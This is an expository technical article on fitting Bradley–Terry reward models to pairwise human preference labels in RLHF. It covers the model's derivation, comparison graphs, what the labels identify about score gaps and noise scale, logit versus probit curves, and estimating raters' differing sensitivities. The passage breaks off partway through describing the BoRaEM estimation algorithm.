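# Identifying and estimating Bradley–Terry reward scores from few raters' pairwise labels

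## Pairwise labels and the Bradley–Terry model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers, usually in three stages. Developers first fine-tune the model on example answers. They then fit a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number for how good the response is. Finally, they train the language model to produce responses that get high numbers. InstructGPT, the OpenAI system that set the early pattern, used 33,000 prompts in the second stage and 31,000 in the third, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

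The raters whose judgements are used to train a reward model usually choose between two responses rather than score each one. The Bradley–Terry model assigns each response a latent score and assumes that the probability of choosing one response over another depends only on the difference between their scores. Fitting a reward model then means looking for scores that make the recorded choices probable.

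### How raters produce the labels

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how people want language models to use stored memories, has a fairly typical set-up. Participants saw a query with two responses, A and B, side by side and compared them on a five-point scale from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better". The researchers discarded 151 of 972 judgements because of incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or other abnormal behaviour, leaving 821 from 87 people.

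The training set usually contains less information than the labelling screen did. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a form in which each entry consists of a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one. One rater's choice between two responses to the same prompt is a comparison, and its recorded outcome is a label. Many datasets have only one label per pair of responses. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) needed at least two annotators per item to measure disagreement, so it had to drop pairs with a single label. It used one dataset with two crowdworkers and two domain experts per item and another with three to five annotators per item.

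Some datasets have raters score each response separately instead, but people have no fixed standard for scoring. A common explanation, which *Preference-Based Learning in Audio Applications* (2025) reports, is that someone who scores items one at a time judges them against the items that came before. A side-by-side comparison shows the rater what to judge each response against. Choosing between two things is also easier than ordering a long list, as *Spectral Methods for Data Science* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2021) points out. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) cites survey research by McCarty and Shrum (2000), who found that forced-choice ranking separated people's preferences better than ratings on a fixed scale, with fewer extreme scores. That evidence comes from questionnaires, so it supports using comparisons for language models only by analogy. Comparisons also don't record absolute quality,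 so a pair of excellent responses and a pair of terrible ones can produce the same label.

Raters are also inconsistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated 75 comparisons in a second session and preferred the same response 68.0% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random choices. Agreement was 73.9% when the first answer had been "much better" and 58.6% when it had been "slightly better". With only 75 repeats, the overall figure has a margin of error of about ten points either way.

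*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes the usual working assumption that each pair has a stable probability of one response winning and that disagreement is noise around it, so enough labels will recover the probability. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues dispute this in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026). In two RLHF datasets, they found inconsistency that leaned in particular directions, and removing the most inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. That figure is for harm classifications, so its size may not carry over to choices between two responses, but the concern still applies because averaging more labels doesn't remove an error that leans one way.

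### The formula

Write $s_i$ for the score of response $i$ and $\pi_i = e^{s_i}$ for its strength, which is always positive. The Bradley–Terry model is

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i+\pi_j} = \sigma(s_i - s_j), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $\pi_i$ turns the first form into the second. If $p$ is the probability that $i$ wins, its log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, equal the gap $s_i - s_j$. A gap of 0 means an even chance, a gap of 1 means $i$ wins 73% of the time, and gaps of 2 and 3 mean 88% and 95%. The formula depends only on gaps, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the win probabilities.

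The repeat experiment gives an idea of how large reward gaps are in practice. A rater who picks a particular response with probability $p$ on each of two occasions agrees with himself with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. Setting this to 0.68 gives $p = 0.8$, or odds of 4 to 1 and a reward gap of $\log 4 \approx 1.39$. The conversion is rough because it treats all 75 pairs as equally hard and the two sessions as independent, though some participants may have remembered their first answers.

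The formula also links different pairs, because the odds of A over C must equal the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) shows how I. J. Good derived the whole model from this one requirement in 1955. The requirement is strong because $n$ responses have $n(n-1)/2$ pair probabilities, and the model has only $n-1$ free numbers to match them. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives rock-paper-scissors as the standard example of failure, since no set of scores can reproduce preferences that run in a circle.

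In 1927 the psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone proposed that each item in a comparison produces a sensation with Gaussian noise, and that the stronger sensation wins. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published the ratio formula in 1929 to rate chess players, and called its parameters *Spielstärken* (playing strengths). Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry independently rediscovered the formula in 1952, and it was named after them. In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce extended it to choices from larger sets, starting from the axiom that the relative chances of choosing two options do not depend on what else is on offer. In the 1970s the econometrician Daniel McFadden developed the random-utility approach into a practical method for studying decisions such as whether to commute by car or by bus.

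### Random utility and the conditional logit

Thurstone's picture leads to the Bradley–Terry formula once the noise has a different shape. Suppose that a rater who reads response $i$ forms an impression $u_i = s_i + \varepsilon_i$, the score plus a random disturbance, and picks the response with the higher impression. Let the disturbances be independent draws from the standard Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve with cumulative distribution function $\exp(-e^{-x})$. Then

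$$P(u_i \le x) = \exp\left(-e^{-(x-s_i)}\right) = \exp\left(-\pi_i e^{-x}\right).$$

Response $i$ wins when $u_j$ falls below $u_i$. To get the probability of that, take each value $x$ that $u_i$ could have, multiply its density by the chance that $u_j$ lies below $x$, and integrate:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \pi_i e^{-x} e^{-\pi_i e^{-x}} \, e^{-\pi_j e^{-x}} \, dx = \int_0^\infty \pi_i e^{-(\pi_i+\pi_j)t}\, dt = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i+\pi_j}.$$

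The middle step substitutes $t = e^{-x}$.

Besides giving the integral a closed form, Gumbel noise has a justification from 1967, due to Thompson and Singh, which Hamilton and colleagues recount. If a sensation is the average of many small stimuli, its distribution tends to the normal, and Thurstone's model follows. If it is the largest of them, its distribution tends to the Gumbel for many kinds of stimulus, and the Bradley–Terry model follows. Nobody knows which is closer to what happens in a rater's head, but it seldom matters much because the two models usually give very similar fits. Pairwise labels can't determine the spread of the noise, because doubling both the noise and all the scores leaves every probability unchanged.

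The source of the noise matters more when there are few raters. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) describes a common interpretation in which each annotator has a fixed personal bias towards each response and always gives the same answer for a given pair, so all the randomness comes from drawing annotators from a population. Under this interpretation, a second label from the same person on the same pair adds no information. The 68% repeat agreement is inconsistent with it, at least in its pure form. Sun and colleagues note that the same formula also follows if the randomness arises when an annotator compares the responses, in which case repeat labels do help. Real labels presumably contain both kinds of randomness.

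The derivation extends to more than two options. With the same noise, the probability of choosing $i$ from a set $S$ is $e^{s_i} / \sum_{k \in S} e^{s_k}$. Economists call this the conditional logit and usually write $s_i$ as a weighted sum of the option's attributes, such as a bus's fare and travel time. The Bradley–Terry model is the conditional logit with two options.

### The likelihood as a logistic regression

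Let $w_{ij}$ be the number of times that raters chose $i$ over $j$. If the labels are independent given the scores, the log-likelihood is

$$\ell(s) = \sum_{i \ne j} w_{ij} \log \sigma(s_i - s_j),$$

where the sum takes each pair in both orders. The maximum-likelihood estimate is the set of scores that makes this as large as possible. A single label contributes $\log\sigma(s_{\text{preferred}} - s_{\text{rejected}})$, and the standard training loss for a reward model is the same expression with a minus sign, averaged over the dataset. Independence is a convenient assumption, and it comes under strain when one rater with settled tastes supplies a large share of the labels.

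The Bradley–Terry model is a logistic regression with no intercept whose coefficients are the scores $s$. For a comparison between $i$ and $j$, let $x$ be the vector with $+1$ in position $i$, $-1$ in position $j$ and zeros elsewhere, and let $y$ be 1 if the rater chose $i$ and 0 otherwise. Then $P(y=1) = \sigma(x \cdot s)$. With three responses A, B and C, a comparison of A with B gives the row $(1, -1, 0)$ and a comparison of B with C gives $(0, 1, -1)$. Ordinary statistical software can fit the model.

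Setting the derivative with respect to $s_i$ to zero gives a condition that any finite estimate must satisfy:

$$\sum_j w_{ij} = \sum_j (w_{ij}+w_{ji})\,\sigma(s_i - s_j).$$

The left side is the number of comparisons that response $i$ won, and the right side is its expected number of wins under the model. So, given which pairs the raters compared and how often, the estimate depends on the labels only through each response's total wins. For example, three cyclic labels (A over B, B over C, C over A) give each response one win, so the three estimated scores are equal. Reversing all three labels gives the same scores.

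### The comparison graph

In the comparison graph, each response is a node, and an edge joins any two responses that raters have compared. The graph determines how labels for one pair inform estimates for another.

In the example with A, B and C, suppose raters compare A with B ten times and choose A eight times, then compare B with C ten times and choose B six times. Nobody compares A with C. The estimated score gaps are $\log 4 \approx 1.39$ between A and B and $\log 1.5 \approx 0.41$ between B and C. They add up to $\log 6 \approx 1.79$, so the model predicts that A would beat C about 86% of the time. It can make this prediction because A and C were both compared with B. Without the comparisons between B and C, the labels would give no information about C's score relative to the others.

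Now suppose raters also compare A directly with C ten times, and A and C each win five. The graph is now a triangle, and the three observed shares no longer fit any set of scores exactly, so the estimated scores can only approximate them.

| Pair | Labels | Fitted probability without the A–C labels | Fitted probability with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 8 of 10 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| B over C | 6 of 10 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
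| A over C | 5 of 10 | 0.86 (prediction) | 0.63 |

The new fit puts C slightly above B because C won nine of its twenty comparisons and B won eight, even though raters chose B over C six times in ten. With ten labels per pair, chance could easily produce a conflict of this size. So could raters who judge A against C by different standards. The fitted scores alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

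### A table of scores, or a network that computes them

In the examples so far, each response has its own free score. This suits Chatbot Arena, where people vote between answers from two language models and each model gets a score. Sun and colleagues cite 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons there. Since each comparison involves two models, that is over 26,000 comparisons per model on average.

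In reward-model data, by contrast, a set of $N$ responses typically comes with only $N/2$ comparisons, because each response is compared with one other response, once. The comparison graph therefore consists of isolated pairs. According to Sun and colleagues, estimating $N$ free scores from random pairings takes at least on the order of $N \log N$ comparisons, far more than such a dataset has. Even with enough comparisons, a table of scores would be useless here, because it has no entry for a response that nobody has labelled yet.

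A reward model therefore computes the score as $s = r_\theta(x, y)$, a function of the prompt $x$ and the response $y$ with adjustable weights $\theta$. The usual design adds a small linear layer to a language model to turn its final internal state into a single number. The likelihood keeps its form, but the unknowns are now the weights. All responses share these weights, so a label on one pair also changes the scores of responses that no rater has compared with that pair. Springall used a simple version in 1973, with the score as a linear combination of known features, which gives a logistic regression on the differences between two items' features. The shared weights make it possible to compare the scores of responses that no chain of labelled pairs connects, but those score differences are only as reliable as the network's generalisation.

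### Identification, existence and accuracy

For any score or gap, whether it comes from a table or from a network, three questions are worth keeping apart:

- Is the quantity identified, meaning that the exact choice probabilities would determine it uniquely, as if labels were unlimited?
- Does a finite maximum-likelihood estimate exist for the labels that the raters actually gave?
- How accurate is the estimate, given the number of labels and raters behind it?

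A reward gap can be identified and still have no finite estimate, or only an imprecise one. Suppose raters have compared A with B ten times, and have also compared B with C. The gap between A and B is then identified. But if they chose A over B all ten times, the likelihood keeps rising as that gap grows, so no finite estimate exists. Fang and colleagues give the general condition for a finite estimate, strong connection, which depends on which items won as well as which were compared. If raters chose A eight times out of ten, the estimated gap is 1.39. Even if the ten labels are independent, though, an exact 95% interval for the probability of choosing A runs from 0.44 to 0.97, so the gap could be slightly negative or larger than 3.5.

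## What pairwise labels determine about the scores

In the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of a choice equal the score gap, so exact choice probabilities determine the size of each gap as well as its sign. This is possible because the model fixes the noise in raters' impressions at one unit and expresses gaps in that unit. If the size of the noise is unknown, the probabilities determine only the ratio of a gap to the noise, which is why econometrics textbooks often state that people's choices do not identify the scale of their utilities.

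### Shifting and stretching the scores

In the earlier example with three responses, raters chose A over B 80% of the time and B over C 60% of the time. If those shares are the exact probabilities, scores of 1.79 for A, 0.41 for B and 0 for C reproduce them. So do 6.79, 5.41 and 5, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change the gaps between them. Doubling the scores does change the probabilities. The gap between A and B grows from 1.39 to 2.77, so A wins 94% of the time. With only about 30 labels on that pair, the difference between 80% and 94% is two standard errors.

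Shifting and stretching the scores are easy to confuse when working with the strengths $\pi_i = e^{s_i}$. Multiplying every strength by $c$ only shifts the scores, adding $\log c$ to each, while doubling the scores requires squaring the strengths.

| Change | Strengths of A, B, C | Scores of A, B, C | A over B | B over C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6, 1.5, 1 | 1.79, 0.41, 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Multiply strengths by 10 | 60, 15, 10 | 4.09, 2.71, 2.30 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
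| Square the strengths | 36, 2.25, 1 | 3.58, 0.81, 0 | 0.94 | 0.69 |

So determining the strengths up to a common factor is the same as determining the scores up to an added constant, as Wu, Junker and Niezink (2022) point out in *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models*. Saying that the scores are determined "up to scale", as the strengths are, would wrongly imply that reward gaps have no definite size.

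### The unit of noise

The derivation from random utility used Gumbel disturbances of a standard size. Now let the rater's impression be $u_i = s_i + \mu\varepsilon_i$, where $\mu > 0$ is the size of the noise. Dividing every impression by $\mu$ doesn't change which is higher, so

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \sigma\left(\frac{s_i - s_j}{\mu}\right).$$

Pairwise labels identify only $s/\mu$, up to an additive constant. For example, a score gap of 1.39 with $\mu = 1$ and a gap of 13.9 with $\mu = 10$ both give a preference probability of 0.80. The labels therefore can't distinguish strong preferences judged erratically from weak preferences judged steadily. Setting $\mu = 1$ is a convention for reporting $s/\mu$. The inverse, $\beta = 1/\mu$, is the sensitivity.

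Notation adds to the confusion, because many texts on discrete choice use $\mu$ for the inverse of the noise size. TFResource's *The Multinomial Logit Model*, for example, gives the variance of the Gumbel noise as $\pi^2/(6\mu^2)$, where $\pi$ is the circle constant. The two conventions agree when $\mu = 1$. Each impression then has a standard deviation of about 1.28, and the difference between two impressions has a standard deviation of about 1.81. A reward gap of 1 is therefore a little over half a standard deviation of the noise in a comparison. Scores can equally well be expressed in other units. Elo chess ratings use 400 points for odds of 10 to 1, so the gap of 1.39 becomes 241 points.

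Bierlaire warns in *Derivation of the logit model* that a scale parameter can exist even if it is unidentified, which matters when someone applies the fitted model in a specific context. If a company replaces hurried raters with careful ones who have the same tastes, the true $\mu$ falls and the win probabilities move away from one half. *Multiple Choice*, a chapter of an econometrics textbook, goes further and concludes that the scale of the coefficients "has no interpretive meaning". That is right if the coefficients are meant to measure utility in a unit independent of noise. But they are also meaningful as changes in log-odds, which anyone with enough labels can check.

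A similar disagreement appears in work on reward models. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) states that binary choices convey only the direction of a preference. Someone may choose apples over oranges and bananas over grapes without revealing which preference is stronger. This is true when each pair is compared only once. If the same person chose apples in 80 of 100 independent comparisons and bananas in 60 of 100, the estimated Bradley–Terry score gap between apples and oranges would be 3.4 times the gap between bananas and grapes.

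Most reward-model datasets have far fewer labels per pair than that, so the sizes of the gaps have to come largely from the network's generalisation between pairs. Kaufmann and colleagues illustrated this in simulations by training a small network with the standard Bradley–Terry loss on 50 pairs of items with known utilities. Over 100 runs, the correlation between true and predicted gap sizes averaged 0.53, both when the simulated raters chose noisily and when they always picked the better item. In the noiseless case, every choice probability is 0 or 1 regardless of the gap's size, so the network could only have learned the sizes from regularities in the items' features. Doubling every predicted gap would leave the correlation unchanged, so it measures how well the network recovered the relative sizes but not the scale.

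### Ratios and willingness to pay

Economists face the problem of the missing unit when they compare two groups of people. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features. The model fitted to one group of raters has weights of −0.6 for each factual error and −0.2 for each extra hundred words, and the model fitted to a second group has weights of −1.2 and −0.4. The second group may dislike errors and length twice as much, or it may have the same tastes and half the noise, and the labels fit both explanations equally well. Swait and Louviere (1993) made this point about logit models. Hess and Train (2017) describe the same pattern among individuals, in which people whose choices depend heavily on factors outside the model have smaller coefficients on the factors inside it.

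Ratios of weights avoid the problem because the noise size cancels. Both groups would accept 300 extra words to avoid one factual error. When one feature is a price, the ratio of another feature's weight to the price weight is the willingness to pay for that other feature.

In a travel-choice example from EPFL (2018), the estimated coefficients were −0.357 for cost and −0.374 for time, with a scale factor of 4.18 for one group of travellers. Multiplying by that factor gives the group's coefficients, −1.49 and −1.56. The ratio of time to cost is 1.05 in both pairs, although the larger coefficients could suggest that the group cares four times as much about both money and time. The model allowed the group's coefficients to differ from the original pair only by the scale factor, so the equal ratios are not evidence that the travellers had similar tastes.

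Utility can also be measured in money from the start. EPFL's *Moneymetric and heteroscedastic specification* fixes the cost coefficient at −1, which puts utility in Swiss francs and turns the other coefficients into willingness to pay. The size of the noise must then be estimated. *utility models*, a documentation page for statistical software, presents the two normalisations, dividing utility by the noise scale or by the price coefficient. Both describe the same choices. Measuring in francs makes two groups' trade-offs comparable, but it doesn't show which group gains more from an improvement, since a franc may matter more to one group than to the other.

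Raters who compare chatbot answers don't normally see prices, but the ratio of two gaps is still meaningful because it doesn't depend on the noise unit. In the example, the gap between A and B is 3.4 times the gap between B and C whatever $\mu$ is. A connected comparison graph with $n$ responses identifies $n-1$ independent gaps in noise units, or $n-2$ independent ratios of gaps if the noise unit is unknown.

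The ratio depends on $\mu$ being the same for both pairs. A reward gap of 1 between two answers about tax law implies the same log-odds of preference as a gap of 1 between two poems. If raters judge tax answers more erratically, the tax gap represents a larger difference in how much they value the answers than the poem gap does. Treating the two gaps as equal differences in value therefore assumes equal noise on both prompts.

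### A free constant for each prompt

Fang and colleagues define identifiability relative to the comparison graph, so only the probabilities for pairs in the graph can be used to determine the scores. If the graph is connected, one constraint is enough, because fixing one response's score fixes the score of every response linked to it by a chain of comparisons. If the graph has several unconnected parts, a different constant can be added to the scores in each part without changing those probabilities. For $n$ responses in $k$ parts, the probabilities therefore determine $n-k$ independent score differences.

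In the usual reward-model data, raters compare responses only within a prompt, so each prompt's responses form at least one separate part. If 1,000 prompts have four responses each, and enough comparisons to connect the four, the data have 4,000 scores, 1,000 free constants and 3,000 identified gaps. With one pair per prompt, they have 2,000 scores and 1,000 identified gaps. InstructGPT's 33,000 reward-model prompts would leave at least 33,000 constants undetermined if every response had its own unconstrained score.

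Using a network instead of a table of scores doesn't remove this freedom. For any function $b(x)$ of the prompt alone,

$$\big(r_\theta(x,y_1) + b(x)\big) - \big(r_\theta(x,y_2) + b(x)\big) = r_\theta(x,y_1) - r_\theta(x,y_2),$$

so if the network can represent $r_\theta + b$, that version fits the labels exactly as well as $r_\theta$ does. The trained network still returns definite numbers for every prompt. Their average level on a given prompt depends on the starting weights, the architecture and the details of training, and the labels do nothing to correct it. If one prompt's best response gets a reward of 3 and another's gets 1, it doesn't follow that raters would find the first response better.

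The same cancellation determines which feature weights the labels can identify. A feature of the prompt, such as its length, is identical for both responses and drops out, so its weight could be anything. Response length does vary within a pair, so the labels identify its weight as long as no combination of other features varies in exactly the same way. They no longer identify it if each response also has a free score of its own, because a response's length never changes and its free score can absorb any effect of length. Fang and colleagues describe this case for fixed features in general, and note that separating the two contributions requires an additional constraint.

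*Deep Ranking with Heterogeneous Effects* (2026) covers a model that adds a learned function of features to each item's own score. Adding a constant to the function also leaves every probability unchanged, so the function needs its own constraint in addition to the one on the item scores. Under the paper's stated conditions, a connected comparison graph then identifies both the item scores and the function. Like the simpler results, this one assumes exact probabilities and does not establish how well a network recovers the function from a limited number of labels.

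*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) notes that Bradley–Terry rewards make it hard to set a trusted threshold separating acceptable from unacceptable responses. A rule such as "accept anything with a reward above 2" would accept more or fewer answers to a prompt if the prompt's offset $b(x)$ changed, even though the pairwise fit would stay the same. More comparisons within each prompt don't help. Setting the threshold would require either anchor labels, which are judgements of single responses against a fixed threshold, or comparisons between responses to different prompts.

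### Choosing the constant

Anyone reporting scores has to choose the constant. The reference constraint sets one response's score to zero, and the sum-to-zero constraint makes all the scores add up to zero. On a connected graph, setting any weighted sum of the scores to zero fixes the constant, provided the weights don't add up to zero. The equation $s_A - s_B = 0$ fails this condition because its weights are 1 and −1. It forces A and B to have equal scores, which may be wrong, and still lets all the scores shift together.

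The constraint doesn't affect gaps or probabilities, but it does affect the standard errors that software prints beside the scores. For the twenty labels in the earlier example, before raters compared A with C, the usual large-sample formula gives the following values.

| Response | Score with C fixed at 0 | Standard error | Score with sum fixed at 0 | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.79 | 1.02 | 1.06 | 0.57 |
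| B | 0.41 | 0.65 | −0.33 | 0.34 |
| C | 0 | 0 | −0.73 | 0.50 |

With C as the reference, each score is a difference from C, so the uncertainty about C appears in the errors for A and B. Wu and colleagues prove that the sum-to-zero constraint gives the smallest total variance of any linear constraint. Here the total is 0.69 with that constraint and 1.46 with C as the reference. They recommend the sum-to-zero constraint because it tends to concentrate uncertainty on the items with few comparisons, while a poorly chosen reference item spreads its uncertainty to all the others.

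The gap between A and B has a standard error of 0.79 under both constraints, so the smaller errors under the sum-to-zero constraint don't reflect more information about the responses. Combining the sum-to-zero errors of A and B as if the two estimates were independent would give 0.66, which is too small because the estimates are negatively correlated. Judging whether A is better than B therefore requires the standard error of the gap itself.

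A common constraint on strengths is that they add up to 1. Wu and colleagues note that this is not equivalent to making the scores add up to zero, which corresponds to strengths whose product is 1. Two tables of results can therefore disagree on every score and still describe the same fitted model. If they do, subtracting one table from the other should give the same difference for every response.

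When the graph has unconnected parts, each part needs its own constraint. Wu and colleagues consider it more reasonable to analyse the parts separately. In reward-model data, this amounts to subtracting each prompt's average reward. A centred reward of 1.06 then means "1.06 above the average of the responses scored for this prompt", and it will change if someone adds a very bad response to the set.

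### Logistic or normal noise

The size of a gap also depends on the curve that turns gaps into probabilities. Thurstone's model, known as the probit when fitted by regression, replaces the logistic curve with the cumulative normal distribution $\Phi$. Its scale needs a convention for the same reason. Bunch's *Estimability in the Multinomial Probit Model* starts from the facts that choices reveal only utility differences and that the scale cannot be determined. A win probability of 0.80 corresponds to a logit gap of 1.39, but to a probit gap of 0.84 if the noise in the difference has a standard deviation of 1. The two numbers differ mostly because the models use different units.

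To compare the curves themselves, one needs a prediction that doesn't depend on the unit. Suppose that A beats B with probability 0.8 and B beats C with probability 0.7. Under the logit, the odds multiply:

$$\frac{0.8}{0.2}\times\frac{0.7}{0.3} = 9.33, \qquad P(A \text{ beats } C) = \frac{9.33}{10.33} = 0.903.$$

Under the probit, the gaps add on the normal scale:

$$\Phi^{-1}(0.8) + \Phi^{-1}(0.7) = 0.842 + 0.524 = 1.366, \qquad P(A \text{ beats } C) = \Phi(1.366) = 0.914.$$

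The predictions differ by 0.0108. A share based on $n$ labels has a standard error of about $\sqrt{0.903 \times 0.097/n}$, so the difference reaches two standard errors when

$$n \approx \frac{4 \times 0.903 \times 0.097}{0.0108^2} \approx 3{,}000.$$

Even with 3,000 labels on A and C, a conventional test would miss the difference about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes roughly 5,700 labels. These figures assume that the probabilities 0.8 and 0.7 are known exactly. If all three probabilities have to be estimated from labels, with each pair labeled equally often, the difference reaches two standard errors at about 5,900 labels per pair, or nearly 18,000 in total. Pooling many triples would spread the labels over more pairs, but a few raters can't settle the question from a handful of pairs.

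Larger score gaps make the logit and probit curves easier to tell apart. If A beats B and B beats C with probability 0.9 each, the logit predicts that C will beat A 1.2% of the time and the probit predicts 0.5%. If the two 0.9 probabilities were known exactly, about 1,000 labels comparing A and C would be enough to separate these predictions by two standard errors.

Ratios of gaps don't depend on the noise unit, but they depend slightly on the curve. For win probabilities of 0.8 and 0.7, the ratio of the gaps is 1.64 under the logit and 1.60 under the probit. For 0.99 and 0.6, the ratios are 11.3 and 9.2. The choice of curve therefore matters little near an even chance in most datasets. But when raters almost always agree on a pair, a substantial part of the estimated gap comes from the assumed shape of the tail.

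### If the curve is unknown

Suppose only that the win probability is some increasing function $F$ of the score gap, with $F(z) + F(-z) = 1$. The win probabilities still determine the sign of each gap, because a response that wins more than half its comparisons with another has the higher score. They also satisfy what Fang and colleagues call strong stochastic transitivity. If A beats B and B beats C at least half the time, A beats C with at least the larger of those two probabilities. If those probabilities are 0.8 and 0.7, A beats C with probability between 0.8 and 1, and different choices of $F$ give quite different values in that range.

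| Distribution of the noise in the difference | Predicted probability that A beats C |
|---|---|
| Uniform (no tails) | 1.00 |
| Normal | 0.914 |
| Logistic | 0.903 |
| Cauchy (very heavy tails) | 0.859 |

About 180 labels on A and C would be enough to separate the Cauchy prediction from the logistic one by two standard errors. A reasonable number of pairwise labels can therefore rule out badly wrong curves, but not the probit.

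If every prompt had only two possible responses, the win probabilities would determine only the order of the score gaps by size. A gap with a win probability of 0.8 is larger than one with 0.7, but any change to the gaps that preserved their order would fit equally well if the curve relating gaps to probabilities changed to match.

A third response adds information because score gaps must add up. Suppose A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time and A beats C 84% of the time. The gaps from A to B and from B to C are equal and sum to the gap from A to C, so on this curve the gap for a probability of 0.84 is twice the gap for 0.70. Other triples fix other points of the curve in the same way.

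Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, turns this into a general result. Suppose that the true gaps are an increasing function $m$ of some other set of gaps that fits the probabilities equally well. Both sets must add up within every triple, so

$$m(u+v) = m(u) + m(v).$$

The only increasing functions with this property are multiplications by a positive constant. The probabilities then determine the scores up to one constant for each prompt and one scale factor for the whole dataset, so ratios of gaps are identified even without assuming a logistic or normal curve. This is enough for Kallus to identify the policy he wants to train. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a related result that, under reasonable assumptions, a ranking of comparisons by preference strength identifies utility up to a linear transformation.

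The result requires that every gap that can occur appear in triples together with small gaps of every size, and that all three pairs in each triple have some chance of being labelled. A few dozen responses with estimated probabilities can determine only a few points on the curve, and only roughly.

Choices between the responses alone cannot determine the remaining scale factor. Song, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Semiparametric analysis for paired comparisons with covariates*, show that multiplying the scores, the covariate effects and the noise by the same positive number changes no outcome. A covariate is a measured circumstance of a comparison, such as the difference between two basketball teams' winning rates in the previous season. They set the unit by fixing the effect of one continuous covariate at 1, much as the travel model fixed the effect of cost.

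The covariate also has to cover the right range. In the paper's toy example, the score gap is 1, the noise lies between −1 and 1, and the covariate is either between 2 and 5 or between −5 and −2. The first item then wins whenever the covariate is positive and loses whenever it is negative. Any gap between 0 and 1 would produce the same wins and losses. If the covariate can also take values between −2 and 2, some comparisons are close enough for the outcome to depend on the gap, and the gap becomes identified.

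Both approaches assume that one noise distribution applies to all the data. If raters are more erratic on some prompts, or some raters are more erratic than others, a win probability of 0.8 can correspond to score gaps of different sizes. Triples from different prompts then no longer determine points on the same curve.

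## Raters who differ in noise, attention or preference

Suppose two raters agree about how good every response is, but one reads carefully and the other skims. Their labels come from the same scores with different amounts of noise. If rater $k$ has sensitivity $\beta_k$, the choice probability becomes

$$P_k(i \text{ beats } j) = \sigma\big(\beta_k (s_i - s_j)\big).$$

At a score gap of 1, a rater with sensitivity 0.5 picks the better response 62% of the time, and a rater with sensitivity 2.5 picks it 92% of the time. A rater who clicks at random has a sensitivity of 0, and one who tends to pick the worse response, whether from malice or from misreading the instructions, has a negative sensitivity.

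One number per rater doesn't capture every difference between raters. A rater may notice some flaws and overlook others, and two careful raters may want different things from a response. A reward model fitted to pooled labels treats all of these differences as noise around a single set of scores.

### Same scores, different sensitivities

As with a single noise level, multiplying every score by $c$ and dividing every sensitivity by $c$ leaves every probability unchanged. *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) fixes the scale by making the sensitivities average 1. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) instead centres the scores and scales them to have a root mean square of 1.

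The constant $c$ can also be $-1$ if the model allows negative sensitivities. This reverses the ranking and changes the sign of every rater's sensitivity, which leaves the probabilities the same but turns honest raters into contrary ones. Making the sensitivities average 1 settles the direction of the ranking by assuming that raters are right on balance. Fixing the root-mean-square size of the scores doesn't settle it, because $s$ and $-s$ have the same size. The direction then has to come from a prior, the starting values or some other outside information.

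The ratio of two raters' sensitivities doesn't depend on $c$, but the labels identify it only if the raters have judged linked sets of pairs. If both have compared A with B many times, and one chose A 62% of the time and the other 92%, their log-odds are about 0.5 and 2.5. The second rater is five times as sensitive. (If A and B are equally good, both log-odds are zero and the pair gives no information about the ratio.)

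A connected comparison graph is not enough to identify both the scores and each rater's $\beta$. Suppose the first rater compares only A with B, and the second only B with C. With $\beta_1$ set to 1, there are two log-odds but three unknowns, namely the two score gaps and $\beta_2$. If the second rater also compares A with C, the difference between the second rater's two log-odds gives the gap between A and B multiplied by $\beta_2$. The first rater's log-odds give the gap itself, so dividing one by the other gives $\beta_2$. Yu and colleagues' main results assume that each judge's own comparison graph is connected, so each judge has a full set of scores to compare with the others'. When a judge's graph is not connected, they need additional constraints.

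Reward-model data typically have one pair of responses per prompt. If each response has its own free score, two raters' sensitivities can be compared only if they labelled some of the same pairs. If a network computes the scores, raters who share no pairs can also be compared. But if one rater labelled only tax questions and the other only poems, the estimated ratio of their sensitivities depends on how the network relates score gaps between tax answers to score gaps between poems.

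### Estimating scores and sensitivities together

With known sensitivities, the log-likelihood is concave in the scores, and with known scores it is concave in the sensitivities. It isn't concave in both together, so an algorithm can stop at a solution that isn't the best one. Shejole and colleagues' estimator, BoRaEM, adds a hidden variable for each label that turns the logistic likelihood into a quadratic one. Write $d$ for the winner's current score minus the loser's. One round then has three steps:

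1. For each label, compute the current log-odds $g = \beta_k d$ and the weight $\kappa = \tanh(g/2)/(2g)$, which equals 1/4 at $g = 0$.
2. Holding the scores fixed, set each rater's sensitivity to $\beta_k = \sum d \,/\, \big(2\sum \kappa d^2\big)$, summing over that rater's labels.
3. Holding the sensitivities fixed, solve a system of linear equations for the scores and centre them.

The algorithm alternates between steps 2 and 3 until the values settle, then returns to step 1.

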